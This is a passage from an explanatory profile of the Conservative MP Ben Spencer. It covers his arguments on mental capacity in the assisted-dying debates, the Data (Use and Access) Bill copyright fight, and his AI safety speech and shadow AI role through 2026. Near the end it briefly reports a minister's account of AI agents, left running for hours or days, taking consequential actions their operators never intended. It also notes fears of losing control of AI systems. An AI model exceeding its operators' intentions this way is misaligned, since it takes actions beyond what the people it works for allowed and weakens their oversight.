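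The fifth amendment would have removed the six-month limit and made more people eligible, which looks odd coming from an opponent. Spencer argued that if the justification is suffering or autonomy, it applies equally to people who are not dying. He said a law confined to the dying implies either that their autonomy counts for more or that their lives are worth less.

Supporters replied that doctors already rely on this test when a patient's life depends on the answer. In Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2025), one asked why a patient who wants a respirator switched off should face a different test from one who wants a lethal drug, when the result is the same. Leadbeater added at third reading that someone with capacity can refuse antibiotics or ventilation without seeing two doctors, a psychiatrist and a social worker, according to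 Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2025). In committee, other supporters said that a new test would mean retraining doctors and protect nobody, and one counted eight people who would assess capacity under the bill, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Fourteenth sitting) Debate* (2025).

These replies work better against MPs who wanted a different test than against Spencer, who wanted to keep the test and add guidance. Eight assessors would not help the woman in his care home example, since she has capacity and all eight would say so. Leadbeater's comparison is harder for him to answer, because a patient who feels like a burden can already refuse treatment and die. He has to show that offering an assisted death creates pressure that the right to refuse does not. He asserted that it would, and said that a request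 is trickier to assess than a refusal, but did not explain why in either speech.

CLADD (2025), a group at King's College London that takes no side on assisted dying, supports him on the narrower point that the bill's approach to capacity has problems. It drafted amendments to address them.

Spencer's two positions on capacity are also hard to reconcile. On 16 May he said that a doctor assessing a mentally disordered patient who wanted to die might need to use the Mental Health Act to get them treated. Three days later he asked Parliament to forbid detention for a patient's own safety unless the patient lacked capacity. Under that rule, doctors could not use the Act to detain patients for their own safety if they had capacity, and only patients with capacity could have had an assisted death. The two positions are compatible if early psychiatric assessment would show that most mentally disordered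 patients who want to die lack capacity, but that relies heavily on a test he describes as "tricky".

His votes on amendments on 20 June were less predictable than his vote on the bill. Parallel Parliament lists him as one of 15 Conservatives who voted No in a division lost by 213 to 266, while 60 of their colleagues voted Aye. The totals match those in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025), with tellers included, for an amendment to remove the presumption that applicants have capacity. Voting against it fits his support for the existing test. He was in a similar minority of Conservatives in a vote lost by 208 to 261, probably on a clause to exclude people whose main motives included not wanting to be a burden. That vote is harder to reconcile with his first speech, and he gave no reason for it when he spoke that day.

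Fox and James reported in *MPs to debate assisted dying again in September* that the bill ran out of time in the Lords in April 2026. Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, brought back an almost identical bill in June, and the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). Opponents again raised concerns about coercion, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists said that too many questions about protecting people with mental illness remained unanswered. Ayes and Noes' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) lists 90 of 118 Conservatives as voting against the bill and 17 for it. These totals do not show whether or how Spencer voted.

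## From the science brief to the AI brief, 2024 to 2026

AI was one part of the science brief that Spencer took on in November 2024. He got a brief devoted to AI only after the government had abolished the department he was shadowing.

### The end of DSIT and the new post

Kemi Badenoch appointed Alan Mak shadow science secretary on 5 November 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Badenoch appoints Alan Mak as shadow science secretary* (2024), and Spencer joined his team the next day. The team shadowed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in February 2023. By mid-2026 Julia Lopez led the team, and Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* lists Spencer as a junior member, with Viscount Camrose and Lord Markham in the Lords.

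On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, announced that he would dissolve DSIT. The government's reasoning, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), was that technology underlies every industry and public service and so belongs in several departments. Spencer's old subjects ended up in three places:

| Subject | Department since July 2026 | Conservative lead since September 2026 |
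|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Alex Burghart |
| Online safety, telecoms, digital government | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Rebecca Paul |
| Science, innovation, new technology firms | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Claire Coutinho |

Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, until then the junior minister for AI. Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) calls the new job cabinet-level. More precisely, Narayan attends cabinet without the status of a full member, according to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). Ball also thought AI was the most fragmented subject after the changes, since the business department had taken on AI adoption and the culture department had taken on the government's AI incubator. He could not tell how much of this Narayan would oversee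 from day to day.

The Conservatives rearranged their own team a few weeks later. Lynch reported in *Kemi Badenoch replaces top Tory economic team in shadow Cabinet reshuffle* (2026) that the reshuffle was under way on 31 August, and Badenoch completed the top tier on 7 September. *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026) includes no post for AI or science and does not mention Spencer, who is too junior to appear in it. Parliament listed him under the Cabinet Office by 8 September. He most likely took up the post between 31 August and that date, but the Institute for Government found it unclear whether the reshuffle had changed the junior ranks at all, and Badenoch could have moved him when DSIT closed.

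Spencer calls himself Shadow Minister for Artificial Intelligence in his November newsletter (Spencer (2026), in *Dr Ben Spencer MP Newsletter #Cobham #Oxshott #Weybridge*), where he describes the work as cyber security, the risks from hostile foreign states and making the most of AI's opportunities. Burghart shadows the Cabinet Office's senior minister, so Spencer presumably answers to him. The government's AI minister attends cabinet, but Spencer has no seat in the shadow cabinet, so the two parties rank the subject differently.

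### The Data (Use and Access) Bill

Spencer's first eight months in the science post coincided with a long fight over a bill that was not intended to deal with AI training. The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the House of Lords in October 2024. It allowed ministers to set up schemes through which customers can have a company pass their data to a competitor or an app. It also created an official register of firms that check people's identity online, gave a legal basis to a digital map of underground pipes and cables, and loosened the rules on decisions computers make without human involvement.

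Parts of the Data (Use and Access) Bill came from a Conservative bill that ran out of time before the 2024 election, so Spencer was scrutinising measures his own party had helped to write. John Whittingdale, who as a minister had taken much of the earlier bill through the Commons, was still debating its successor on 7 May 2025. In the closing speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Spencer said he suspected Whittingdale was looking forward to being finished with the bill.

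The dispute was over copyright. Companies train generative AI on vast amounts of text, images and music, much of it in copyright. British law generally requires the owner's permission to copy a protected work, and the exception for analysing text and data by computer covers only non-commercial research. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on widening that exception. Under its preferred option, commercial AI developers could train on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner had opted out.

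Under this change, a company would no longer have had to ask a novelist before using a sample chapter from her website. She would have had to object in advance, in a form that web crawlers could read. Even with the opt-out, she might have had no way of finding out whether a company had used her chapter, which would have made it hard to enforce her rights under either the old rule or the new one.

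Spencer replied for the opposition when a minister presented the plan to MPs the next day. He praised both the creative industries and the technology sector, and said that "while we need science to live, the arts make life worth living", according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He saw many opportunities in generative AI but considered the creative industries a special case. His party, the Conservatives, had itself proposed a copyright exception for commercial AI training, with no opt-out, when in government in 2022. It dropped the proposal the following year after the creative industries protested. Spencer spoke for the opposition again in a Westminster Hall debate in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025).

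Peers who opposed the government's plan tried to amend the data bill because it was the most readily available legislation. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, led them. Her amendments changed as the bill moved between the Lords and the Commons, but they mainly aimed to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used, which would have solved the novelist's second problem. The Lords added a first version in January 2025, and the government removed it in the Commons. On 7 May ministers offered to publish an economic assessment and a report on the subject instead. In his closing speech that day, Spencer paid tribute to Whittingdale and to Caroline Dinenage, another Conservative former minister, for speaking "with passion" about protecting copyright.

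The Lords put a disclosure requirement for AI companies back into the bill on 12 May, and two days later the Commons removed it by 297 votes to 168. The Labour government said the new duty was premature. The Liberal Democrats and the smaller parties had fewer than 168 MPs between them, and few Labour MPs rebelled, so a large share of the 168 must have been from Spencer's party, the Conservatives. At question time earlier on 14 May, Spencer had told the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, that MPs would be voting later on accurate public-sector data, according to Parallel Parliament. He was probably referring to a separate amendment on how official records show people's sex, which the Conservatives supported and the Commons also rejected.

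The two Houses disagreed several more times before the Lords gave way on 11 June 2025, and the bill became law on 19 June. The Data (Use and Access) Act does not require AI companies to disclose what they train on or create the exception the government had wanted. It gave ministers nine months to publish the economic assessment and the report, with a progress statement due after six. The Lords did more to secure that concession than Spencer could in the Commons, because the government has no majority in the Lords and Conservative peers could help defeat it there.

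Spencer spoke for creators, but also for AI companies that want more data. In December 2025 he asked the government what it was doing to secure "lawful access to reliable datasets for training". The word "lawful" leaves room for licensing, but he did not say how much the companies should pay for data, or whom.

### The speech of 10 December 2025

Spencer's fullest statement on AI comes from a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety, called by Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley. Spencer spoke after the backbenchers, and much of what he said makes sense only as an answer to them. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* has the text.

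Spencer began with the record of the previous Conservative government, which had held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and founded the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. He then accused ministers of being "completely inconsistent" about legislation. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation for the most powerful models, but Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, had suggested to a committee that month that there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. Spencer argued that the uncertainty damaged public confidence and put companies off investing.

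Spencer's complaint about uncertainty is reasonable but an odd basis for a policy. Ministers could end the uncertainty by quickly passing a strict law or by permanently ruling one out, and he did not say which he wanted. He gave no example of an investment lost because of the delay. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, had also given a less damning account of the same hearing, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). She said Kendall had promised to legislate wherever AI threats required it but had not committed to a single AI bill.

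Spencer said that regulating AI was "far from straightforward" and that Britain should not follow the EU's approach. The EU's AI Act, which Mohamed had cited as an example to follow, sorts uses of AI by risk and sets stricter rules for the riskier ones. Spencer did not say which of its rules he objected to. He went on to say that the country needed a plan for schools to teach the right skills and for workers to retrain, but such a plan would do nothing to make a powerful model safer.

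Onwurah, who used to work for the communications regulator Ofcom, had given the best answer to this caution before Spencer spoke. To encourage innovation, she said, governments had held back from regulating the internet, and a few large companies had come to dominate it, with less variety and less safety than people might want. If she is right, light regulation can hurt the small domestic firms Spencer wants to help. He had himself complained in June 2025, in a question recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the government was awarding contracts to dominant foreign corporations over British companies.

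Spencer then used the phrase that best sums up his view, "AI must always be the agent and never the principal". In law and economics, a principal decides what to do and an agent does it on the principal's behalf, as an estate agent sells a house for its owner. Spencer meant that people should set the aims and AI should only carry them out. Almost nobody in the debate would have disagreed, but he named no rule that would keep an AI system within its instructions. The law has many such rules for human agents because they often exceed theirs.

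Spencer ended the speech with defence, which he called perhaps the most pressing issue. Some MPs had spoken of an existential risk from the most powerful models. He answered that it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI development. He argued that AI was already indispensable to defence, that drones had transformed the war in Ukraine, and that Britain therefore had to build its own capabilities quickly, with its allies where possible. That meant dealing with high energy costs and a shortage of investment.

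Mohamed, by contrast, feared that developers would lose control of their own systems, and he quoted leading researchers who shared that fear, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. An uncontrollable system is dangerous whoever builds it, and the builder is also at risk. A hostile government may well cheat on a treaty that holds back its army, but it has its own reasons to keep control of its machines. Spencer's argument also applies only to international agreements. Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, whatever Russia or China did. Mohamed wanted an AI bill, and pointed out that the AI Security Institute depended on companies' goodwill. Spencer claimed credit for the institute but did not say whether it should have legal powers.

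Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, raised a difficulty for the defence argument. She said that armed forces are already building these models into weapons, although nobody fully understands how the models work. She described herself as an optimist and said that regulation need not stifle innovation. Spencer wants Britain to move fast in the area where a misbehaving system could do the most damage. He might reply that falling behind an enemy is worse, and in wartime he could be right, but he would still need a way to tell when a weapon is safe enough to use.

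Narayan, then a junior minister, replied for the government. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025), he said the institute had tested more than 30 models, and he pointed to a new offence covering AI models made to produce child sexual abuse material. He stopped taking interventions with two minutes left.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Spencer's own opinion. He used "we" when he warned about the EU and welcomed the government's action on abuse images, as a spokesman does when announcing a party position. His line about agents and principals is more distinctive and may be his own. He hardly drew on his medical career. Mohamed had described "AI psychosis", in which people develop psychotic symptoms, or their symptoms worsen, while using chatbots, and the Liberal Democrat Danny Chambers had talked about people turning to chatbots for mental health advice. Spencer had spent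 years treating and studying psychosis, but he mentioned these issues only in passing, as "regulated advice".

### Chatbots and children

He did take up one related danger, chatbots that encourage suicide and self-harm. The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties mainly on search engines and services where users see what other users post. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and generates its own replies may be neither. In the speech he said that he and other MPs had been pressing ministers to clarify this, and that the government had commissioned work to look for loopholes.

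This was the most specific part of the speech, and later events supported it. By 20 May 2026 the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots within the law (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Kendall also said that day that she meant to act by the end of the year on the results of a consultation about children online. Spencer was one of several people who raised the problem, so he can take only part of the credit.

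Spencer has followed his party's campaign on social media, which the Conservatives want to ban for under-16s. Laura Trott, the shadow education secretary, led the campaign. In March 2026 Spencer raised children's safety in a committee meant to consider technical regulations under the Data Act. The minister, Ian Murray, told him the government disagreed with how the Conservatives had put forward their new clause and wanted to consult first, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision)* (2026). By July, when Ball described the reorganisation, the government had proposed its own ban for teenagers. The culture department is responsible for that ban, so Rebecca Paul now leads on it for the Conservatives, and Spencer's role has presumably shrunk.

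### Defence, cyber security and frontier AI in 2026

On 18 March 2026, Spencer told Kendall that "modern warfare is technological warfare" and asked whether she had put drones, space, cyber or chips first when discussing defence investment with the defence secretary, according to the text on Parallel Parliament. He wanted the money to go to research and development in British companies. This is consistent with his complaint about foreign contractors and with the December speech, in which he treated national security and industrial policy as almost the same argument.

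The events of that summer were harder to fit into Spencer's framework. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents in which AI agents, left alone for hours or days to finish a task, had done consequential things that their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases. In Spencer's terms, these systems were agents acting for human principals, yet they went beyond what those people wanted. These failures did not require a hostile state's involvement.

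The government responded on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described two pilot schemes that had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and he extended the programme. He said officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, so that organisations would report near misses.

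Two details in the statement bear on Spencer's argument of the year before. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the United States to keep the institute's access to models before their release. That tends to support Mohamed, since an institute with a legal right of access would have less need to negotiate for it. Narayan also promised to explore how British expertise in hardware could help to verify what AI developers say about their systems. If inspectors could check from the chips whether a country was keeping to an agreement, nobody would have to trust a hostile government, and the charge of naivety would be much weaker. Such checks are still at an early stage, so for now Spencer has some grounds for his scepticism about treaties.

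In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in every field. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed the ban, and the government said it was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Spencer does not appear to have taken a public position on it. His December speech suggests he would oppose it on the grounds that hostile states would keep developing AI anyway, but he gave that speech before the summer's incidents and may have changed his mind. He has not published proposals for rules on frontier AI (the most capable models), and in his November newsletter he mentions risks from hostile states but not loss of control.

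Burnham has since moved closer to the language Spencer used. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that countries must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, and he read out part of it in an exchange transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the letter, the institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go. Spencer can hardly object to the principle, which is nearly his own. Any objection would be to the plan to get other countries to sign up to it. Burnham intends to make AI central to next year's G20.
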